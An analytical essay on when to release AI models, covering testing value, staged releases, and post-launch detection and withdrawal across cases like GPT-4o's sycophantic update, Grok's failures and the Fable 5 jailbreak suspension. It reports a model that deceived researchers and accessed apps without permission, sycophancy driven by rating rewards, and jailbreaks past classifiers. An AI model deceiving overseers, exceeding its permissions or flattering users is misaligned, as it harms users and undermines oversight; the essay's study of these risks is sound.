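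Losing ground to a rival can also matter less than it seems. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, within weeks of announcing a slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. It shows that a company can slow down alone and still release its model, but it was too short to show how far a longer delay would set a company back.

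Finally, a result that wouldn't change the decision is worth nothing to the person making it. In the simplest case, which Gans describes, a technology's benefits exceed even its known harm, so a regulator would keep using it whatever the test found. The result is also worth nothing if a developer's managers have already decided to ignore a bad one. The rule can account for this by multiplying the benefit of waiting by the chance that the developer would act on the discovery. If that chance is 20%, the benefit in the open-weight example falls from 40 to 8, and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

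Before running a test, a developer should agree which results would stop the release, which would lead to extra safeguards and which would change nothing. If no result would change anything, the developer should choose a different test or give the decision to someone else, rather than skip testing because its own managers are stubborn. A result can also be useful to others, such as a bank choosing a model, even if the developer ignores it.

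### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at completing tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). In the tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, including by accessing apps without permission. The New York Times also reported that the model had not met safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

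The check finished and revealed the problem while OpenAI could still change its decision, and OpenAI acted on the result. The flaw was also specific to this model, so the argument that a rival would release anyway was weak.

Once a test has found a flaw, the developer knows it is there, and the 5% probability no longer applies. In the hosted example, withdrawing a flawed model after launch still leaves harm of 100. If each month of delay loses 10, the developer should be willing to spend up to ten months fixing the flaw before launch, so OpenAI could cancel without being unusually cautious.

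OpenAI probably also lost less by cancelling than a developer usually would. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so its customers already had new models. It had also trained GPT-6.1 largely within a week. The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons, but it's weaker evidence of what a company would do with a flagship model that had taken a year to build and had no substitute.

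The tests were in time for the public launch only, since OpenAI had already trained the model and let it act during testing.

The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that puts journalists in touch with scientists, collected responses in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

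Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. If OpenAI's retrained model passes the same tests, it may have learned to behave well only in situations like those. To find out, OpenAI would need tests it hadn't used in the retraining, and someone would have to write and run them before the next launch date.

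## Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model to a small group first, watch what happens, and decide before each larger release whether to continue. A serious flaw may then harm a few dozen organisations rather than millions of people. This only works if the early stages can reveal the flaw and the developer is prepared to stop.

### Designing a stage

The developer has to decide who gets the model first. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, suggests that auditors and expert red-teamers could have access before the public. These testers are likely to find ways around the safeguards, but the developer needs ordinary customers to find problems the testers would probably miss, such as safeguards that keep interrupting an accountant's work.

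A staged release can also restrict what people do with the model. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to make its Astra model widely available but to keep the most advanced hacking abilities for a group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Restrictions can also be contractual. OpenAI shared its early language model GPT-2 with research partners who agreed to use it only for internal research and not to pass it on, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

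Next, the developer needs to know what it is measuring. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted its June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. A developer should also count sessions (separate conversations or tasks), because ten complaints in a thousand sessions are far more worrying than ten in ten million.

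Before each stage begins, the developer should write down which results would permit the next one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it would widen access to Astra's hacking abilities once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Nobody outside the company can check whether that condition has been met, and an employee who wants to delay the next stage can't easily cite it. A more useful condition would be three million sessions without a confirmed case of a particular harm, with every report from those sessions investigated.

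Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a release, and everyone involved has to know who that is. Before GPT-5.6's public launch, a source told Axios that the Trump administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). If a company believes the government has cleared its model, and the government believes the decision is the company's, each may rely on the other to stop a bad release.

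### Why open weights come last

Publishing the weights can only be the last stage, because it immediately and permanently gives the model to every group the developer was saving for a later stage.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places releases on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. More open releases are easier for outsiders to examine, but the developer has less control over their risks. Staged release fits oddly on this scale because it is a way of moving between the other levels. It can also overlap with one of them, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and made the model at each stage downloadable.

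*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives a more practical sequence, in which the developer first hosts the model for a few selected customers, then for a wider group, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would start earlier, by publishing research papers and the general architecture before anyone can use the model. The interviewee would also release the weights only near the end. Publishing the design first has its own risk, because it can help others build a similar model.

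*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises two other proposals. Under Shevlane's "structured access", a developer offers a model only through an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Seger and colleagues recommend against unrestricted release of the most capable models and suggest staged or gated access instead. MAIAM would sort users into tiers by purpose, such as learning or frontier research, and put regulators in charge. A developer that runs its own stages has a conflict of interest because it earns more by ending them, and giving regulators control would reduce that conflict. But regulators would need enough skilled staff to judge the applications, and some applicants would lie about their purpose.

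A successful hosted stage isn't enough to justify publishing the weights, because the partners normally use the model with its safeguards on. The developer still has to test a version without those safeguards.

### How long a stage has to last

With ordinary software, even a tiny first stage can catch a disastrous fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million of them crashed, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

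CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent these more frequent configuration files to everyone at once. Even if only one computer in ten had crashed, a first stage of 30 computers would have had a 96% chance of revealing the fault. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages too.

A flaw in an AI model can be much rarer. If it appears once per million sessions on average, the chance of it appearing at least once in *n* sessions is:

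*1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ*

| Sessions in the stage | Chance that the flaw appears |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 26% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

The last row is the 3/*n* rule applied to a stage.

Someone also has to notice the harm and report it. Suppose the first group runs 100,000 sessions a day, so three million sessions take 30 days. If reports take ten days to reach the developer, which then needs five days to investigate, the stage has to last at least 45 days:

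*minimum length = sessions needed ÷ sessions per day + reporting delay + time to investigate and decide*

If users report only half of the cases, the developer needs six million sessions for a 95% chance of hearing about at least one, and the minimum rises to 75 days. Having ten times as many users would cut the original 30 days to three but would not shorten the other 15.

The reporting delay depends partly on what the developer asks of its partners. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners had to send an update every four weeks, so a problem they found the day after one update could wait 27 days for the next, unless they chose to write sooner. Automatic monitoring can find some harms within minutes if they are visible in the conversation. It helps much less if someone uses the model to steal a password, then uses the password to break into an account a month later.

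The 3/*n* rule can also help a developer decide how much larger to make the next stage. If one stage passes without a failure, a stage with ten times as many sessions could contain about 30 failures. After three million sessions without a failure, expanding to 100 million sessions a day could mean 100 failures on the first day. That may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but if it is a successful cyberattack, the developer needs smaller steps or stronger evidence.

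Old conversations can give some evidence without exposing anyone to the new model. Before previewing GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with Sol's predecessor, had Sol rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the new replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy, and the share with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%.

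By the usual approximation, a developer would need about 235,000 live replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small. Replaying old conversations is therefore a good way to save time during a stage. But it can't show how people will behave once they discover what the new model can do, and rewriting only the last reply can miss problems that build up over several replies.

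### GPT-2, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Developers have staged releases for different purposes. The table compares OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 and GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to November 2019 | From 7 April 2026 | 26 June to 9 July 2026 |
| Groups | The public, with a larger version at each stage; four research partners | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | About 20 companies, then a wider preview, then the public |
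| Main purpose | To look for misuse before publishing larger versions | To let defenders fix software before attackers had similar tools | To test the safeguards and let the government examine the model |
| What was learned | Little sign of misuse, at least by amateurs | People fixed flaws far more slowly than the model found them | Enough for OpenAI to make "many changes" |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing a version with 124 million weights in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone, including potential attackers, could download the published versions, so OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people with little technical skill discussing misuse there, but no direct evidence of it. The researchers couldn't rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much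 harder to observe.

Partners at Cornell University found that as GPT-2 grew larger, its ability to fool human readers improved by smaller amounts, which was useful to know before publishing the largest version. But by then, withholding that version achieved less, because students at Brown University had published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated people could replicate GPT-2 whatever OpenAI did.

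With Mythos, Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. By 22 May, after about six weeks, its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security experts checked 1,752 of the flaws Mythos had rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real and 62% deserved that rating.

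Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, but knew of fixes for only 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic was probably missing some fixes. Still, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and found that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The number of installed fixes is therefore a better measure of the defenders' head start than the number of flaws found.

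Glasswing probably taught Anthropic much less about how to protect a public version. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards, so Glasswing's partners can hardly have spent long testing those safeguards. By 12 June the US government had restricted the model, reportedly over a jailbreak, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

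OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before an American model's launch. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users got access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The preview began with around 20 companies that the government had approved to take part (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

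During the preview, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman later said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). The preview apparently affected what OpenAI released, though the changes could have ranged from better filters to more paperwork.

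The preview lasted 13 days. If the companies together ran 100,000 sessions a day, they had a 73% chance of encountering a flaw that appears in one in a million sessions. But if reports took ten days to reach OpenAI, it could have learned before launch only about flaws encountered in the first three days, and the chance of encountering such a flaw in that time was 26%. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that OpenAI widened the preview when it announced the launch date, but that was only about two days before the launch. A few people had used the model for longer. Pietro Schirano, head of MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it for months.

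### How staging fails

Early release groups usually contain no attackers, because the developer chooses people it trusts. OpenAI's approved partners had little reason to misuse GPT-5.6, so their good behaviour was weak evidence that the safeguards worked. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would try to misuse a model. A million public users would include about 100 of them, while 500 vetted employees would probably include none.

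The developer therefore has to provide its own attackers. OpenAI continued expert red-teaming during the preview and ran an automated search for jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a specialised AI chip. Even so, it warned at launch that people would discover new jailbreaks (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*).

Stages may also end on a fixed date, whatever the developer has learned by then. Solaiman describes staged release as happening over "a predetermined amount of time", but notes that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. When OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview, it already planned a general release "in the coming weeks". Developers can reasonably give customers an expected date, but if partners use the model less than expected, that date can arrive before there have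 been enough sessions. The developer should set a minimum number of both days and sessions, and move the date if necessary.

Some harms develop too slowly to appear in a short stage. If it takes users six weeks to become dependent on a model, a two-week stage won't contain a single case, even with a million users. Other harms appear only when many people use a model at once. Twenty companies using a model to write tender documents won't overwhelm the officials who read them, but 20,000 might.

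Small groups sometimes do reveal such problems. Open-source maintainers were already overloaded when only Anthropic and about 50 partners had Mythos, because a powerful model was creating work for a small number of people. During a stage, a developer can look for similar bottlenecks by asking both the model's users and the people who receive its output how they are coping.

Access can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Solaiman points out that users can also share passwords or screens, which the developer can't fully monitor.

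The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking access, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic made the second Glasswing group meet security requirements before getting access, which should lower the risk for each partner. If someone leaks a password to a hosted model, the developer can at least cancel the password.

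### Who gets early access

Selecting partners gives some organisations a valuable tool before everyone else. The first Glasswing members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). They could look for flaws in their own products before smaller rivals could do the same. Even the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without obtaining access, according to a New York Times report cited in Buntz's *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos* (2026).

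OpenAI raised a similar objection to its own preview of GPT-5.6. It wrote that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and partners abroad. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a wider release, but defenders are still worse off without the tools. Solaiman adds that restricting access leaves important decisions with the company that built the model, which concentrates power.

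The main reply is that large suppliers' software runs in many other organisations, so fixing it protects those organisations too. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted that the release needed to be restricted. The second Glasswing group also covered more of the organisations that a large attack would affect, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

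That is a good reason to start with large suppliers, but it doesn't help a small company that wrote its own software, because no Glasswing partner will check that software. Anthropic responds that weaker public models can already find many flaws. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. Anthropic didn't say how serious these were, so the figure can't be compared with the 75 open-source fixes. Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would eventually need the most advanced tools, but in early June it was giving about 200 organisations access to Mythos.

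OpenAI took a broader approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for defensive security work, and opened it to thousands of developers, Neowin reported. This helps more defenders but makes it more likely that an attacker gets access. OpenAI combined the two approaches when it launched GPT-5.6 publicly. Everyone could use the general model, but people and organisations had to qualify for its more sensitive hacking functions. Tarre reports that they also needed physical security keys or similar hardware to keep access to the most specialised models.

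Restricting a model's dangerous functions seems better than keeping the whole model from the public, provided that small defenders can qualify for full access. But outsiders need to know how the company chooses who gets it. OpenAI declined to name the organisations testing Astra's full abilities, though it could have published its selection criteria without naming anyone.

The harm to defenders left out of a restricted stage depends on when attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. A small hospital may have nobody who could use Mythos, and would benefit more if its suppliers used the model to fix the hospital's software. But the suppliers have to write those fixes, and the hospital has to install them, before attackers have a similar model.

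## Finding and withdrawing flawed models after release

Within days of a launch, the public has used a model more, and for stranger purposes, than any testing team could. A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model, but how much harm this can still prevent depends largely on the detection time, which is the time from when a flaw starts having effects to when someone able to stop them finds out.

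### The GPT-4o flattery update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

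OpenAI watched user feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which considerably reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for more than three days before the prompt change, and for up to five days in all.

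The update passed OpenAI's checks because of how OpenAI had trained and tested it. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The test relied on much the same evidence as the training, so it mostly confirmed that the training had worked, and another month of testing would probably have favoured the same version. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery.

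Some staff who tested the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI says these testers didn't explicitly raise sycophancy. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against the release, and that managers approved it because it brought users back more often.

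The formal evaluations did not detect the sycophancy on either account. If The Decoder's version is right, managers also overruled a check that had worked. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and promised to block launches on testers' judgement even when the A/B results look good, which addresses both problems.

### Grok in July 2025 and the following winter

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, in which old code made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist views. xAI removed the code. The company thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify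 the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

xAI said that the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok. If so, even a very long evaluation of that model would have been blind to it. Testers would have had to try the whole product, and try it again after every change to the surrounding software.

The old code may not be the full explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also told Grok over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. If that instruction contributed, part of the fault was live for days rather than 16 hours. Without knowing how xAI tested either change, outsiders can't tell whether a check could not detect the fault, was overruled or did not exist.

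Grok's next major failure lasted longer. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Many used it to undress women, and sometimes children, in real photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and about a week later it said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

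A tester could have discovered this flaw in minutes, so late testing is an unlikely explanation. The victims' complaints were public within days, and most of the exposure came from the time xAI took to act on them. Its restrictions had no effect on pictures that people had already saved and shared.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations because of its skill at hacking. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

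Most of the red-teaming before launch was encouraging. In a public contest described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), participants made about 100,000 attempts to get past the safeguards. They found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one that would unblock most or all hacking tasks. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable, and they couldn't use highly automated attacks. All 2,000 attempts in a private contest on Fable itself failed, but that contest was brief.

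The UK AI Security Institute made more progress in less time. Within a few hours of access, its red-teamers got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably make it complete a whole one. The institute described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so this was a borderline result at best. Anthropic disclosed the result on launch day.

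That same week, Amazon researchers testing the public version found a way past the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

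On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an export control order barring every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Fable had been public for about three and a half days.

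Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The institute's check was late, because at launch the institute was still testing whether its attack could be extended to complete tasks. The other tests seem to have been unable to detect Amazon's technique. Anthropic would dispute that anything failed, since it had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable and had built further defences around the classifiers.

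If the institute started about three business days before launch, a test of 20 business days would have ended around 1 July, when Fable came back. By waiting for it, Anthropic would have lost little more than the three and a half days during which the model was public. This is partly hindsight. The longer test might have missed Amazon's technique, and Anthropic had little reason to expect the order. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

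### The dispute over severity

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released on the evening of the order, called the bypass narrow and said that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

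The government worried more about the model's capabilities than about what Amazon had obtained from it. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them could be a serious risk.

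Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have obtained by the same route. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which favours the company's view. But nobody independent had established that view by 12 June. Two weeks later, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, still described the incident's severity as contested and attributed this to the lack of a standing process for judging it.

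Anthropic has since drafted a scale with its partners that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other criteria, and Amazon's technique would presumably score zero or close to it. The criteria are sensible, but a company that wants to keep selling its model shouldn't be the only one scoring. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce and assess each reported jailbreak.

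While this happens, the developer has to decide whether to leave the model on. Pausing it is worthwhile if:

*chance that the flaw is serious × harm per day if it is > cost of a day offline*

Suppose a day offline costs $20 million and a serious bypass would cause $400 million of harm a day. The developer should pause the model if it puts the chance that the bypass is serious above 5%. If a comparison with weaker models lowers that chance to 1%, the developer should restore the model. Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of 12 June, so it could plausibly have paused Fable for a day or two, shown the results to officials and avoided a suspension of more than two weeks. The officials may not have accepted this, given their existing quarrels with the company.

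### What a withdrawal repairs and what it costs

Switching Fable off closed the bypass. Anthropic could also look for earlier misuse, because it keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to study jailbreaks and attacks. A developer that learns of a new technique can search its records for earlier uses, close the accounts involved and warn possible victims.

Developers can trace every use of a bypass through stored conversations only if they discover it before the earliest records are deleted. If conversations are kept for 30 days and a bypass surfaces six weeks after its first use, the records of the first 12 days are gone. Keeping conversations for longer would help, but it would reduce the privacy of everyone who uses the model harmlessly.

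The suspension also cut off Mythos 5 users for at least two weeks, although the flaw didn't concern them. They were vetted defenders whose version had no hacking safeguards to bypass. They could presumably return to the older Mythos Preview, since the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models.

Some of the disruption continued after Fable came back. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Users then get an answer from Opus 4.8, which is better than a refusal but worse than what they asked for. Suppose people start 10 million sessions a day, the classifiers flag 4% of them, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the classifiers catch all 1,000 malicious sessions, 399 of every 400 flagged sessions are harmless. Flagging 5% would reroute another 100,000 harmless sessions a day without catching any more malicious ones.

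Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in biology from the start. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that it sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8 because misuse could be catastrophic, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate researchers. Stricter filters are a reasonable emergency measure, but they can easily become permanent because a developer gets far more blame for a successful attack than for a thousand clumsy answers. Setting a review date when the filters are introduced helps prevent this.

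OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update was much easier, because it had kept the previous version and could restore it in a day. But restoring an old version only solves the problem if that version lacks the flaw. The Decoder notes that the March version OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems of its own.

### Harms that take months or years to show

OpenAI had signs of those problems before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Sam Altman and other company leaders received puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years by then. A new voice feature in May 2024 had prompted OpenAI to study the chatbot's effects on its users for the first time, and it published the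 results with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ten months later, in March 2025.

Problems with companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, have taken even longer to discover. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and admitted users aged 13 and over in most countries. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after using it for about ten months. His mother sued in October 2024, alleging that he had become dependent on a chatbot. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, more than three years after its launch. The companies agreed to settle the mother's lawsuit in January 2026, so no court decided how far the chatbot was to blame.

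Suppose a harm takes ten months to develop and affects one young user in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would have to follow 30,000 young users for ten months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Following more users wouldn't shorten the ten months.

The developer also has to recognise that its chatbot caused the extra cases. If 100 of the 30,000 would have become seriously ill anyway, the chatbot raises the expected number from 100 to 103, but that number commonly varies by ten in either direction by chance. Detecting such a small increase would take a comparison group and millions of users, or careful study of individual cases.

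Any check for harms like these will be late if the developer gives everyone access on the first day. Postponing the whole launch for a year or more is rarely realistic, and a company that did so would be testing a model it was about to replace. But a developer can decide who gets access first without proof of harm. It could start with adults, survey long-term users at three, six and twelve months, and admit teenagers only if the results are reassuring. Adults may react differently from teenagers, so this would reduce the risk but not remove it. Excluding teenagers at first would also avoid taking a companion away from teenagers who had grown attached to it.

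### Abilities found after release

Some flaws stay hidden because nobody has yet learned how to use the model well. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised a GPT-3 model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI was already selling access to the model, which hadn't changed. Earlier tests had badly underestimated its ability. Better software tools can also improve a model's performance at hacking or laboratory work.

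Methods of attack improve too. CNAS reports that by January 2026 red-teamers had spent 1,700 hours testing Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February the UK institute developed a stronger automated attack that works on models whose weights are secret. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The January result may have been correct at the time but a poor guide to the defences' strength a month later.

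A developer should date its safety conclusions and repeat the important tests when a major new attack or tool appears. This needn't take much time. A developer with five models in service would spend ten days a month on it if one new method appeared each month and each model took two days to test. If a test finds a problem, the developer can update the filters on a hosted model but can only warn people about an open-weight one.

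A flaw can also become less dangerous with age. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before anyone else would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would not help an attacker. A developer that has withdrawn a model should periodically repeat its comparison with other models, because the model may become safe to restore even if it hasn't changed.

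### How long discovery takes

There seems to be no systematic record of how long after release people find flaws in AI models, or of who finds them. The table compares the five cases with the clearest dates.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Launch to alarm | Alarm to main remedy | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2 days | Blind evaluations; testers possibly overruled |
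| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Users of X | Hours, by xAI's account | Hours | Unclear; blind if xAI tested only the model |
| Grok's image editing, winter 2025–26 | Victims and other users | About a week | About two weeks | Unclear, but not late |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers | 2 days at most | 1 day or more | Late for the UK institute; blind to Amazon's technique |
| Character.AI and young users | A bereaved mother | 25 months to the first lawsuit over a death | 13 months | Late |

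These cases don't show that people usually find flaws within a week. They are in the table because they made the news, and sudden public failures are far more newsworthy than gradual private ones. Anyone on X could see Grok's posts, but the same fault in private conversations might have gone unnoticed for months. The table also leaves out flaws that developers found themselves and fixed quietly, so outsiders may look better at finding flaws, relative to companies' own staff, than they are.

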